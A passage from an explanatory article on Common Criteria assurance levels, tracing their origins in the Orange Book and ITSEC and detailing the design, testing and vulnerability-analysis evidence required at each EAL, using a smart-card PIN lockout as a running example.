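# Graded assurance levels: how deeply evaluators must understand a design before it is certified

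## What an assurance level certifies, and where the levels came from

An assurance level is a grade for how thoroughly an independent evaluator has examined a product before an official body certifies it. Assurance means grounds for confidence that the product meets its stated security or safety claims. The best-known grades are the seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) of the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, published as ISO/IEC 15408. Evaluators mostly test a product from the outside at EAL1, and by EAL7 they also check mathematical proofs about its design. Safety engineers in aviation, industry and car-making have their own grades, which rise with the harm a failure could do. Researchers now ask whether such a scheme could work for trained neural networks, whose inner workings no engineer wrote down.

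The chip in a smart card that creates electronic signatures holds a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can sign in the owner's name. A government that wants to issue these cards can check for itself that they sign documents, but it cannot easily check that the key stays secret when a thief with laboratory equipment measures the chip's power consumption or sends it commands that nobody thought to try. Much of the evidence is in the design and source code, which manufacturers usually keep confidential, and few buyers employ people who could assess it.

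On 27 May 2026, French certifiers approved a smart card program from IN Smart Identity France at EAL5+ (the plus sign means that the developer added requirements from outside the EAL5 package). Five days later, American certifiers approved Juniper's operating system for a family of network switches at EAL1. Both products appear in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a database of nearly 7,000 certificate records. The grades alone are not enough to conclude that the card is more secure than the switch.

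### Who does what

The developer hires an accredited testing laboratory and supplies the product and the documents the chosen level requires. The laboratory's evaluators examine these and write a technical report with a pass or fail verdict. A national certification body oversees the laboratory and publishes the result. The buyer must then judge whether the certified product suits their purpose. Since the developer picks the laboratory, a buyer who knows neither of them depends heavily on the certification body's oversight.

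Member countries of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates, so a developer need not repeat the evaluation in each market. The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Some participants, including the United Kingdom since 2019, accept certificates but do not issue them.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in *Common Criteria*, tells buyers that a certificate is neither an endorsement of the product nor a warranty. It advises them to consider the vendor's reputation and country of origin as well, and to check what the laboratory evaluated, which requires the certification report and a document called the security target.

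### The security target

The security target states what a product is claimed to protect, against what threats, and which requirements evaluators will hold it to. It starts by describing the security problem. For the signature card, the threats would include a thief who tries to read out the key, and the assumptions might include that the issuing office loads the keys in a guarded room. The document also defines the "target of evaluation", the hardware and software under examination, which can be only part of the product on sale.

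The developer derives functional requirements, which specify what the product must do, from the security problem. For example, the card must refuse to sign without the right PIN and block itself after three wrong ones. The security target separately lists assurance requirements, which specify how to establish that the card behaves this way. The developer might have to supply a design description of the part that checks PINs, and the evaluator might have to confirm that the description is complete and that test results agree with it. Common Criteria (2022), the edition now in general use, defines assurance as the grounds for confidence that the target of evaluation meets its functional requirements.

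A developer who writes the claims can write easy ones. Protection profiles give buyers a partial defence. A protection profile states the security needs for a whole type of product, such as firewalls or passport chips. User communities and governments help to draft it, and many security targets then follow it. Publishing security targets is another defence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (December 2025) calls the security target a key element for understanding the scope of a certification, and requires the EU's cybersecurity agency to publish the one behind every certificate in the European scheme.

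Keeping functions and assurance separate lets each vary independently. A device with one simple function can undergo the deepest examination, and a product with many protective features can get a light one because its buyers require no more. An assurance level therefore measures the examination, not the security of the product. The EAL5+ on the signature card and the EAL1 on the switch record how much evidence evaluators demanded for two different sets of claims. The level is still relevant to security. If two cards make identical claims, a buyer has more reason to believe those of the card that evaluators examined more deeply, and developers tend to repair the flaws that evaluators find.

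A product can pass a sound evaluation and still have "residual vulnerabilities", the standard's term for flaws that only an attacker stronger than the one assumed in the security target could exploit. A certificate also covers only a particular version, so installing a security fix can mean giving up the certified version. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned of a critical vulnerability that affected a certified Cisco router and advised users to install a newer release, which it noted had not been certified under the Common Criteria. ISO and IEC also caution in the new edition of the standard's introductory part (ISO/IEC, 2026) that evaluators who use unsuitable methods or examine irrelevant properties can produce meaningless results.

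### Scope, depth and rigour

The Common Criteria rest on the premise that more evaluation effort yields more assurance. Effort can increase in scope, depth and rigour. Scope is how much of the product the evaluators examine, from only the code that handles PINs and keys to the card's entire operating system. Depth is the level of detail they examine, from a description of the card's commands, through the design of its internal modules, to source code and circuit drawings. Rigour is how structured and formal the work is, from reading an explanation in prose to checking a proof. Scope and depth can vary independently, and each EAL fixes a combination of all three.

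The stated aim is to use the least effort that gives the assurance needed. Part 5 of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which defines the levels, presents them as a scale that balances the assurance obtained against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. EAL2 may therefore be a better choice than EAL6 for a product that guards little of value, even though EAL6 would give stronger grounds for confidence. The scale assumes that effort yields confidence at a worthwhile rate, but whether it does in practice is an empirical question.

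The names of the upper levels depend on rigour (EAL5 is "semi-formally designed and tested", EAL7 "formally verified design and tested"). The standard distinguishes three degrees of formality in a description. Here is the signature card's blocking rule in each.

| Degree | What the description uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | Ordinary language | "After three wrong PINs in a row, the card refuses all further attempts." |
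| Semiformal | A restricted notation with defined meaning | A row in a state table. State: *k* tries left, *k* > 0. Input: wrong PIN. Next state: *k* − 1 tries left. Output: refuse. |
| Formal | A restricted notation with defined meaning and a mathematical basis | For all states *s* and PINs *p*: tries(*s*) = 0 ⇒ verify(*s*, *p*) = (*s*, refuse) |

The informal sentence is easy to read but leaves a good deal open. For example, it doesn't specify whether an attempt counts if an attacker cuts the power after the chip has compared the PIN but before it has recorded the failure. If it doesn't count, the attacker can keep guessing forever. A state table makes this kind of gap easier to spot, since an evaluator can check that every combination of state and input has a row. According to the formula in the last row, once no tries remain, the card refuses every PIN and its state does not change. An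 engineer can combine this formula with similar ones for the other commands, including the one that unblocks the card, and try to prove that no sequence of commands gets a thief past the block.

Such a proof covers the description, and it applies to the physical chip only if the chip matches that description. Evaluators need separate evidence that it does.

### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

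Graded evaluation of this kind began with the US Department of Defense, which wanted to buy commercial computers that could hold classified information. In 1983 its Computer Security Center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book from the colour of its cover, and the department issued a revision in 1985. The book ranked systems on a single scale, from D, for systems that did not qualify for a higher class, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

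Each higher level could require more features, more evidence, or both. At C2 a system had to hold individual users accountable for their actions. At B1 it had to attach labels such as "secret" to data and enforce rules that users could not override. At B2 the developer also had to supply a formal model of those rules and search for covert channels, which are hidden paths through which a program can leak information. A1 required the same features as B3 but more evidence, chiefly a formal specification of the design and a verification that it agreed with the model. The top level therefore already separated what a system does from how well someone has established it, though the scale as a whole did not.

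The Orange Book's single scale for features and evidence was convenient for the multi-user military computers of the day, because a procurement officer could specify both by writing "B2" in a contract. It suited other products badly. For example, a signature card does not need secrecy labels on files, but its maker would have had to include them to qualify for the more rigorous evaluations.

The *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC), issued in 1991 by France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, separated the security functions and assurance that the Orange Book had combined in a single scale. The sponsor of an evaluation stated the product's functions in a security target and chose an assurance level separately. The levels ran from E1 to E6, with E0 for products whose evaluation had failed to give adequate assurance. They graded confidence that the developer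 had built the functions correctly. Evaluators also had to judge whether the functions, if built correctly, would be effective against the threats. For buyers used to the Orange Book, ITSEC offered predefined sets of functions with names such as F-B1, which make it possible to match ratings between the two schemes.

| Orange Book class | ITSEC functions and level | Common Criteria level (approximate) |
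|---|---|---|
| C1 | F-C1, E1 | EAL2 |
| C2 | F-C2, E2 | EAL3 |
| B1 | F-B1, E3 | EAL4 |
| B2 | F-B2, E4 | EAL5 |
| B3 | F-B3, E5 | EAL6 |
| A1 | F-B3, E6 | EAL7 |

The bottom two rows have the same functions and differ only in assurance, which is how the European notation shows what distinguishes A1. The last column specifies no functions, so a product at EAL4 need not have features similar to those of a B1 system.

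Under the European approach, a grade of E6 meant little to someone who had not read the security target, because the claims behind it might be trivial. European and North American governments developed the Common Criteria together from the early 1990s, partly to address this problem. The first version appeared in 1996, and a substantially revised second version became an ISO/IEC standard in 1999. The Common Criteria kept the security target and the separate assurance scale from ITSEC, and took the protection profile from the *Federal Criteria*, a 1992 American draft. Buyers could use a protection profile to set common functions for a type of product, as the Orange Book had done for operating systems. The Common Criteria also added EAL1, a cheaper entry level below the old scales.

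### The 2026 editions

ISO and IEC published new editions of the standard in April and May 2026, keeping the seven levels and changing little of substance. For Part 5, the forewords list only updated terminology and corrected mistakes. In Part 3, the catalogue of assurance requirements, ISO/IEC revised the terminology and restored one missing developer duty in the requirements for formal security models. The 2022 edition changed more. It moved the EALs into their own part and allowed different portions of one product to be examined at different depths.

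The members of the recognition arrangement do not appear to have adopted the 2026 editions yet, although no public statement settles the matter. The arrangement's news page carried no notice of adoption at the end of May, and the Canadian scheme's bulletins up to late July do not mention the new texts. Combitech's *Current certifications* shows that one certification body's 2026 certificates for office printers still cite the 2022 version, but this is weak evidence because those evaluations probably began before the new editions existed. ICCC's *Common Criteria (CC)*, the abstract of a talk for the standard's annual conference in Rome at the end of September, describes joint work by ISO and the arrangement "aimed at the 2026 CC/CEM", which suggests that the arrangement's own version was still in preparation. CENELEC (2026) already lists the new parts as European standards, but that does not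 bind the arrangement.

A lag would be normal. The 2022 edition also came out first as an ISO/IEC standard, and the arrangement published its own version that November. Laboratories could still start evaluations under the previous version until the end of June 2024 (Common Criteria, *Publications*), and later in some cases. Copyright may be a further obstacle this time. In March 2026 the ISO working group responsible for the standard reported that the wording of the copyright terms between ISO and the arrangement was still under discussion, and that it had referred the question to its parent committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, *Liaison Statement*, 2026). The delay should matter little to anyone reading a certificate, since the arrangement's members already treat the EALs of successive versions as equivalent.

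## What evaluators must see of the design at each Common Criteria level

A Common Criteria level is a list of requirements that the standard's drafters selected from a larger catalogue. Six families of requirements in that catalogue concern design and determine how much of the product's inner workings the developer has to disclose and explain. EAL1 includes requirements from one of these families, while EAL6 and EAL7 include requirements from all six.

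### How a level is assembled

The catalogue has four tiers. A class covers a broad subject, such as development (ADV) or tests (ATE). A family covers one kind of evidence within that subject. For example, ADV_FSP covers the functional specification, which describes how anyone outside the product can interact with its security functions. A family contains one or more components, numbered from least to most demanding, so ADV_FSP.4 is stricter than ADV_FSP.3. A component consists of elements, which are the smallest requirements that evaluators can meaningfully check.

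The Common Criteria mark each element with a letter, D for what the developer does, C for what the evidence shows and E for what the evaluator does. The table below paraphrases the elements of ADV_IMP.1, the component that brings source code into an evaluation at EAL4. This component covers the "implementation representation", a description of the product detailed enough for a manufacturer to build it without making further design decisions. For software this is usually source code, and for a chip it can be circuit diagrams or layout data.

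| Element | What ADV_IMP.1 requires |
|---|---|
| Developer (D) | Make the implementation representation of all the security functionality available. Supply a mapping between the design description and a sample of it. |
| Evidence (C) | The representation is detailed enough to build from without further design decisions, and is in the form the development staff use. The mapping demonstrates that design and sample correspond. |
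| Evaluator (E) | Confirm, for the selected sample, that the information meets all the requirements on the evidence. |

"Security functionality" means every part of the product that must behave correctly for the functional requirements to hold. It includes parts that have no security purpose but could violate a requirement if they behaved incorrectly.

Each level consists of whole components, with at most one from any family, and includes everything those components depend on. ADV_IMP.1 depends on a modular description of the design and on documentation of the programming tools, so evaluators who get the source code also get a guide to it. The Common Criteria lists 13 components for EAL1, 24 for EAL4 and 26 for EAL7. Above EAL4, the drafters mostly replaced components with stricter ones from the same families. They added only two families, both about design.

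A developer can go beyond a level by adding a component from a family the level does not include, or by replacing a component with a stricter one from the same family. This is called augmentation, and the plus sign in "EAL4+" indicates it. Whoever claims an augmented level must justify the addition. A developer cannot remove components from a level, so nobody can claim EAL4 without giving evaluators the source code. A developer also cannot augment a level in a security target that claims exact conformance to a protection profile.

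The plus sign doesn't show what the developer added, so a buyer has to look in the security target. One EAL4+ product may have only an extra procedure for handling reported flaws, a common choice because no EAL includes one. Another may have undergone the vulnerability analysis that belongs to EAL6, a much more demanding addition.

### The six families of design evidence

The numbers in this table are those of the components. A dash means that the level requires nothing from the family.

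| Family | What the developer supplies | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | Description of the external interfaces | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Security architecture (ADV_ARC) | Explanation of why nobody can bypass or tamper with the security functions | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design description (ADV_TDS) | Description of the internal parts and how they work together | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
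| Implementation representation (ADV_IMP) | Source code or hardware equivalent | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Internal structure (ADV_INT) | Justification that the internals are well structured | – | – | – | – | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Formal policy model (ADV_SPM) | Mathematical model of chosen security rules, with a proof | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |

The final draft of ISO/IEC's 2026 edition has the same numbers. The component names in the new edition's catalogue are almost unchanged, though ISO/IEC now call the policy model a "formal TSF model" (TSF is short for the security functionality). Internal structure starts at 2 because its first component covers only a chosen part of the product, such as an isolated cryptographic module, and the drafters reserved it for special cases.

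Under these families, the developer traces each functional requirement to the interfaces that carry it out, each interface to the parts of the design behind it and, from EAL4, those parts to source code. Some requirements are hard to observe from outside. For example, a signature card may have to erase a PIN from its working memory after checking it, and no command shows whether it did. Under the Common Criteria, the functional specification or the tracing should still list such requirements, so that they are not missed in later steps.

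### Subsystems and modules

Design descriptions divide a product into large parts, called subsystems, and smaller parts, called modules. A subsystem's description gives an overview of what it does and how. A module's description should be detailed enough for a programmer to write the module without making any further design decisions. The signature card might have separate subsystems for commands from the card reader, PINs, signing keys and permanent memory. The PIN subsystem might contain separate modules for checking a PIN, changing it and unblocking the card.

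In the 2012 version of the Common Criteria, a module description is good enough if new code written from it would present the same interfaces, use other modules in the same way and do an equivalent job. The public specification of TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, is detailed but fails this test because programmers can implement TCP in many ways and add to it. An evaluator needs to know what the programmers of the product under evaluation did.

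The term "subsystem" is deliberately vague so that developers can divide a product in whatever way suits it. A very simple product may need only module descriptions. For a complex one, the 2012 version warns that an enormous amount of module-level detail would be "incomprehensible" without subsystem descriptions. An evaluator with 500 accurate module descriptions and no overview might know what each module does but still be unable to explain how the card blocks itself.

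### Parts that enforce, support or do not interfere

Few products are small enough for evaluators to examine every part equally closely. The standard therefore distinguishes parts by their relation to the functional requirements:

- Enforcing parts carry out a requirement directly. On the card, the module that compares PINs and counts failures is enforcing.
- Supporting parts make no security decision, but enforcing parts depend on them. The memory driver that stores the number of remaining tries is supporting, because the lockout fails if the driver does.
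- Non-interfering parts play no role in any requirement. They can still belong to the security functionality because of where they run. The Common Criteria give the example of floating-point arithmetic that runs in an operating system's privileged mode for speed. If an attacker replaced that code, the replacement could interfere with anything.

The drafters concede that the choice of boundaries is "somewhat subjective". For example, in the code that decides whether a user may open a file, the narrowest view is that only the few lines comparing the user's rights with the file's settings are enforcing. Wider views include the function around those lines, then the code that calls the function and must act on its answer, and then everything the function itself calls, perhaps including a routine that sorts the list of permissions. Developers also have an incentive to classify as little code as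 possible as enforcing, since enforcing parts need the most documentation.

Higher levels depend less on how the developer classifies parts of the design. At EAL2, the developer can describe supporting and non-interfering subsystems just well enough to show that they are not enforcing. At EAL4, enforcing modules need a full description of their security-related interfaces, and at EAL5 supporting modules need one too. From EAL6, every module needs the same description, whatever its label. The 2012 version describes this as a shift of responsibility from developer to evaluator for deciding which parts need close examination.

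### EAL1 to EAL3: interfaces and subsystems

Suppose the same signature card were evaluated at each level, and consider only its lockout rule, which blocks the card after three wrong PINs in a row.

At EAL1 the developer supplies a functional specification that gives the purpose, method of use and parameters of every enforcing or supporting interface. The entry for the command that checks a PIN could read "VERIFY. Purpose: confirm the cardholder's identity. Use: send before signing. Parameter: PIN." The developer also traces the lockout requirement to this command. The evaluator sends three wrong PINs, then the right one, and sees that the card refuses it. The evaluator can then explain what the card does in the cases they tried, but not why. Under the Common Criteria, an EAL1 evaluation is meant to be possible without the developer's help and at minimal cost, so it could hardly go much deeper.

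EAL2 requires the developer to describe the parameters as well as list them. Under the Common Criteria, "parameter i is an integer" is not an acceptable description, but it is acceptable to say that the integer is the number of users currently logged in. For enforcing interfaces, the developer must also describe the security-related actions and the error messages they produce. This matters for a second command on the card, which changes the PIN and takes the old PIN as a parameter, because a thief could use it to guess the PIN. At EAL1 the specification has to list the old PIN among the parameters, but at EAL2 it also has to describe what happens when the old PIN is wrong. If the description does not mention the counter, the evaluator has found either a gap in the document or a way around the lockout.

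The developer also supplies a basic design at this level. The evaluator can use it to explain that both commands pass the PIN to the PIN subsystem, which decides, and that the memory subsystem stores the number of tries left. The Common Criteria says this should take no more effort than good commercial practice, and suggests EAL2 for older systems whose full development records are not available.

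The security architecture description, also new at EAL2, covers properties that outsiders can seldom observe directly. The developer must explain how the product starts up securely, keeps programs with different privileges apart, protects itself from tampering and prevents anyone from bypassing its security functions. For the card, the developer must show that another program on the same chip cannot overwrite the number of tries, that no signing command can skip the PIN check, and that switching the card off and on does not restore lost tries. This family has only one component, but its demands still grow because the explanation must be as detailed as the description of the enforcing parts of the design. At EAL4, the developer must therefore explain the same properties at the level of modules.

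At EAL3 the developer must describe what the enforcing subsystems do to enforce the requirements, not just summarise it. The developer must also describe the interactions among all subsystems and summarise what the supporting and non-interfering interfaces do. The evaluator can now check, for example, that the command for reading the card's serial number has no effect on the lockout, whereas at EAL2 the developer could leave out that command's actions. The developer can still meet these requirements without substantially re-engineering the product.

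### EAL4: modules and a sample of the source code

From EAL4 upward, the developer must describe every external interface equally fully, break the design down into modules and make the source code available. The description of a module that checks PINs could read, "If no tries remain, refuse. Otherwise reduce the stored number of tries by one, then compare the PIN. If the PIN is correct, restore the number of tries to three and accept."

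```
tries = read_counter();
if (tries == 0) return REFUSE;
write_counter(tries - 1);
if (!same(pin, stored_pin)) return REFUSE;
write_counter(3);
return ACCEPT;
```

The informal rule left open whether an attempt counts if an attacker cuts the power before the card records the failure. The order of the lines settles this. The card deducts a try before it compares the PINs, so the attacker loses the try anyway. A description of the subsystems might not show this, and a tester without the design could find it only by thinking of the attack and timing it correctly. With the module description and the code, the evaluator can explain why the attack fails, provided `write_counter` does what its name suggests.

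The developer must make all of the security functionality's source code available, but the evaluator has to check only a sample of it against the design. According to the 2012 version of the Common Criteria, evaluators need access to all the code so that missing information never cuts an analysis short, but reading it all would be impractical in almost all cases and would most likely yield no more assurance than a targeted sample. The mapping from design to code serves as an index to the source. Since nobody knows in advance which portions the evaluator will want, the developer can either map all the code at the start or wait for the evaluator to choose.

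A developer who worries about leaks can insist that evaluators read the source code at a site the developer chooses, rather than hand over a copy. The code must be in the form that the programmers use, so that evaluators can run automated tools on it and be more confident that it is the code behind the product, not a tidied copy in a word-processor file. Source code alone can be ambiguous. In the programming language C, for example, instructions to the compiler can include or leave out whole stretches of a program, so the developer must also supply the scripts and tools that determine the final program.

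The case for sampling is reasonable, but the drafters offer no data for the claim that a full reading would add little. A targeted sample depends on the evaluator knowing where to look, and that knowledge comes largely from the developer's design description. Suppose a programmer left in a factory test command that resets the number of tries, and the design doesn't mention it. A sample of the modules described as enforcing could miss it. Access to all the code offers some protection, because the evaluator can search for every call to `write_counter` and read the code around it. This works only for dangers that the evaluator thinks to search for.

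According to the Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line. A developer with sound commercial practices can usually write the missing documents, map the code and correct what the evaluators find without rebuilding the product.

### Why obfuscated code is not enough

Some developers run their source code through a program that makes it hard to read. The program replaces names such as `tries` with meaningless ones, removes comments and rearranges the logic. The first two lines of the PIN check might become `a=f3();if(!a)return k1;`, which a compiler handles as easily as the original.

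The Common Criteria class obfuscated source code as a barrier to understanding and analysis. The developer must disclose the tools or algorithms that produced it so that evaluators can have the readable version. Evaluators also use this information to judge whether the obfuscation has damaged any security function. The requirement applies even though anyone could build the product from the obfuscated code without further design decisions, and even though its structure may be closer to the finished product than the readable original is, if the compiler processes the obfuscated code.

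The rule means that complete and exact information about a product is not sufficient if evaluators cannot understand it. This also bears on the weights of neural networks. The stated objection is that such code may take significantly longer to analyze. With unlimited time, a skilled evaluator could presumably work out what `f3` does, but evaluations have budgets, and evaluators who spend time deciphering code have less time to find flaws.

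### EAL5 and above: products built for analysis

Up to EAL4, a badly organised product can in principle pass if the developer describes its structure accurately. At EAL5, the developer must instead "design and implement" all the security functionality so that it has well-structured internals, and must justify the claim that it does. The evaluator then does their own analysis of the structure. The reasons given in the Common Criteria are that well-structured software is less likely to contain flaws and is easier for both developer and evaluator to understand.

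Products vary too much for the standard to fix a single test of good structure. The developer instead names the criteria, normally from the engineering literature for that technology, and the evaluator judges the product by them. For conventional software, the 2012 version offers guidance on two properties:

- Cohesion is how closely the tasks within a module belong together. A module with a single purpose is best, and one that performs unrelated tasks is worst.
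- Coupling is how modules depend on each other. They should communicate through documented calls. It is worse if they share variables, and worse still if one reaches into another's internals.

Normally only one module should be responsible for the contents of a shared variable. A second may share the responsibility if the developer justifies it, but more than two is unacceptable.

Suppose that the card's modules for checking, changing and unblocking a PIN all write the number of tries directly. The lockout may work correctly, and an accurate description of this design could pass at EAL4. At EAL5 the design would violate the guidance, because three modules control one variable. The developer could fix this by letting only one module write the number and having the others call it to request changes. To find out whether anything can restore lost tries, an evaluator would then need to study only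 that module and the list of its callers.

The guidance lets developers depart from the ideal for speed or compatibility if they justify it and the code remains understandable overall. Because the developer names the criteria and the evaluator applies them with discretion, two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same code. The requirement still moves work earlier in development, because a technical writer can document a finished product, but giving it a good structure may require programmers to rewrite it. This fits the Common Criteria's remark that developers of EAL5 products probably planned for that level from the start.

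EAL5 also requires semiformal descriptions of the interfaces and subsystems. In a state table for the lockout, one row would cover a command to change the PIN that gives a wrong old PIN when *k* tries are left. The card refuses, and *k* − 1 tries remain. Another row would give the same result for a loss of power during the comparison. The semiformal requirement can add only a little rigour, because in the 2012 version semiformal documents differ from informal ones only in presentation, and consistent prose in a standard template with a glossary can qualify.

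For the lockout, the fuller description of supporting modules could matter more. At EAL4 the developer had to give only the memory driver's purpose and its interaction with other modules, such as "stores the number of tries at the PIN module's request". At EAL5 the description must also cover the driver's security-related interfaces and what they return. Suppose it states that `write_counter` returns once the new number is queued, a moment before the chip stores it permanently. The card may then compare the PIN before the deduction is permanent, and an attacker who cuts the power in that moment gets a guess that isn't counted. The PIN module is correct as written, but its programmer made a wrong assumption about the driver. An EAL4 evaluator might have found the flaw too, but only if the sample included the driver's code.

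At EAL6 every module gets a full semiformal description, and the developer must map the entire source code to the design. If the factory test command is still in the code, it now matches nothing in the design description, and the developer has to explain or remove it. The internals must also be free of excessive complexity, which the Common Criteria measure by the number of decision points and possible paths through the code. Unused and redundant code also counts against the developer. These requirements reflect an old idea in computer security that the mechanism that checks every access should be simple enough to analyse completely. EAL6 is also the first level to require a formal model of selected security rules, with a proof that the product as modelled cannot reach an insecure state.

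EAL7 adds a formal version of the functional specification and of the subsystem descriptions. One of the formulas might extend the card's blocking rule to the command that changes the PIN:

tries(*s*) = 0 ⇒ change(*s*, *old*, *new*) = (*s*, refuse)

The developer must prove that the subsystems' behaviour is a correct and complete refinement of the behaviour specified at each interface. For the lockout, the evaluator can then explain why the PIN and memory subsystems together, as specified, never allow a fourth guess through any command. The developer must also describe every error message in the code, including those that should never appear in use, and explain any that no command triggers. The proof is not required below the subsystem level, so module descriptions remain semiformal, and the design is still linked to the source code by a mapping that evaluators check by other means.

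The Common Criteria limit the practical use of EAL7 to products whose "tightly focused security functionality" suits extensive formal analysis. The evaluators' handbook, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), contains about ten pages on checking the design description at EAL5 but only about one for EAL7, so a laboratory evaluating at EAL7 probably has to agree on much of its method with the certification body.

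### Whose understanding the evidence tests

The Common Criteria give the same purpose for the specifications and design documents at every level, which is for evaluators "to understand the security behaviour". Evaluators can do some of their duties without much understanding, such as using a checklist to confirm that a document contains all the required items. But each component for the functional specification and the design description also requires them to determine that the document is an accurate and complete rendering of the functional requirements, which is hard to do well without knowing how the product's security functions work. No one tests evaluators on the product, so the certification body has to infer their understanding from the reasoning in the technical report.

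The documents also help evaluators judge how well the developer understands the product. The Common Criteria make this explicit for the formal model, which helps the evaluator to judge "how well the developer has understood the security functionality". They attribute inadequate products to the developer either misunderstanding the security requirements or making a mistake in carrying them out. Testing can expose both kinds of error, but a wrong result does not always show which occurred. A written design helps evaluators tell them apart. If the description of the PIN check puts the comparison before the deduction, the designer overlooked the power cut, but if only the code has the wrong order, a programmer made the mistake.

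This evidence about the developer is indirect, especially at the lower levels. A company can hire a consultant to write the documents after the product is finished. The documents then show that the consultant understood the product, but the engineers who will write the next version may not. The structural requirements from EAL5 upward are harder to satisfy this way, because evaluators compare the claims with the code. A consultant can describe three modules that all write the same counter, but someone who understands the code has to reorganise them.

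## Testing, attack and how the expected attacker sets the level

Evaluators check that the design documents agree with one another. They also use the documents to find where the developer's tests are thin and where an attacker might get in. The Common Criteria grade this work in two classes of requirements, tests (ATE) and vulnerability assessment (AVA). The numbers below are again component numbers, from Common Criteria (2022).

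| Family | What it grades | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (ATE_COV) | How fully the developer's tests cover the external interfaces | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Depth (ATE_DPT) | How far into the design those tests reach | – | – | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Functional tests (ATE_FUN) | The developer's test plans and results | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
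| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | The evaluator's own tests | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | The evaluator's search for ways to break the product | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

### Tests that follow the design inward

At EAL1 only the evaluator has to test, by sending commands to the signature card and comparing its responses with the specification. From EAL2 the developer must also provide test plans and results. The evaluator repeats a sample of these tests and adds others. At EAL3 the developer's tests must cover every external interface and, for the first time, show that the subsystems interact as the design describes, for example that the PIN subsystem passes the reduced number of tries to the memory subsystem. Testers cannot observe this through a card reader, so they need a simulator or a debugging version of the card.

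Evaluators first read source code at EAL4, mainly to look for vulnerabilities. The tests at that level don't have to go any deeper than at EAL3. Tests reach the modules at EAL5 and the source code at EAL7, where the evaluator also repeats all of the developer's tests.

Deeper tests can expose errors that stay hidden at the interface. For example, the memory driver's `write_counter` returns while the new number is still in a queue. A tester who sends three wrong PINs will always see the card block, because the number eventually reaches permanent memory. But a module test that reads permanent memory as soon as `write_counter` returns would find the old number there.

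Below EAL7, evaluators repeat only a sample of the developer's tests. Under the Common Criteria evaluators' handbook, a sample without errors gives some confidence in the whole set. An error in the sample puts the whole set in doubt, and the developer cannot restore confidence by correcting the errors found. The evaluator may then have to enlarge the sample or stop sampling. Where the standard does not provide for sampling, the handbook does not allow it on grounds of a product's size or complexity.

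### How evaluators look for weaknesses

Tests of this kind compare the product with its description, but an attacker will try things that the description doesn't mention. Vulnerability analysis therefore starts from what an attacker might do. At higher levels, evaluators search more systematically and see more of the design. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, sets out the evidence for each component.

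| Component | Level | How the evaluator searches | Evidence added | Attacker the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | Survey of public sources | Security target, user guidance, the product | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Unstructured, from experience of similar products | Interface specification, design, security architecture | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | Focused on parts that arouse suspicion | Selected source code, results of design tests | Enhanced-Basic |
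| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | Methodical, to a plan fixed beforehand | The implementation representation, no longer only a selection | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | Methodical, at an advanced level | Nothing further | High |

Evaluators consult public sources at every level. For AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, they need to know what appears on security mailing lists and in regular bulletins. From AVA_VAN.3, the search extends to conference papers and university theses. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, asks evaluators to record which databases and search terms they used and to also look up third-party components. Its *Scheme Note 22* (2020) requires them to search again if more than 30 days pass before the final report.

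A focused search begins with what the handbook calls an area of concern. For example, an evaluator may find the description of the command that unblocks the card oddly complicated. They know of no attack yet, but the complexity is a reason to examine the code. In a methodical search, the evaluator decides beforehand what to examine and which flaws to look for. They might check each command that accepts a PIN to see whether malformed input could stop the card from deducting a try.

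The handbook groups attacks into five kinds, which apply to the card as follows:

- Bypass: the thief uses a forgotten factory command that resets the number of tries.
- Tampering: the thief cuts the power or shines a laser on the chip to disturb the PIN check.
- Direct attack: the thief guesses PINs.
- Monitoring: the thief works out the key from the chip's power consumption.
- Misuse: the issuing office follows incomplete instructions and leaves the card in an insecure state.

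The handbook suggests a way for evaluators to find hidden commands without suspecting anything in particular. The evaluator exercises every documented interface in a debugging mode, notes which modules never ran, and reads their code. This would reveal the factory command even if the design documents omit it.

Direct attacks are the easiest to quantify. The handbook's example is a network terminal that accepts numbers of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 7 × 8 × 9 × 10 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures, but the count resets after five minutes, so a patient attacker can make 60 guesses an hour. The attack takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours, and requires no skill. The signature card locks permanently after three wrong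 guesses, so a thief has a 0.03% chance of guessing a four-digit PIN if it is random.

### How evaluators score an attack

Most attacks have no such formula, so evaluators score the effort they need. This score, called attack potential, is the sum of five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months respectively; 19 for anything longer |
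| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
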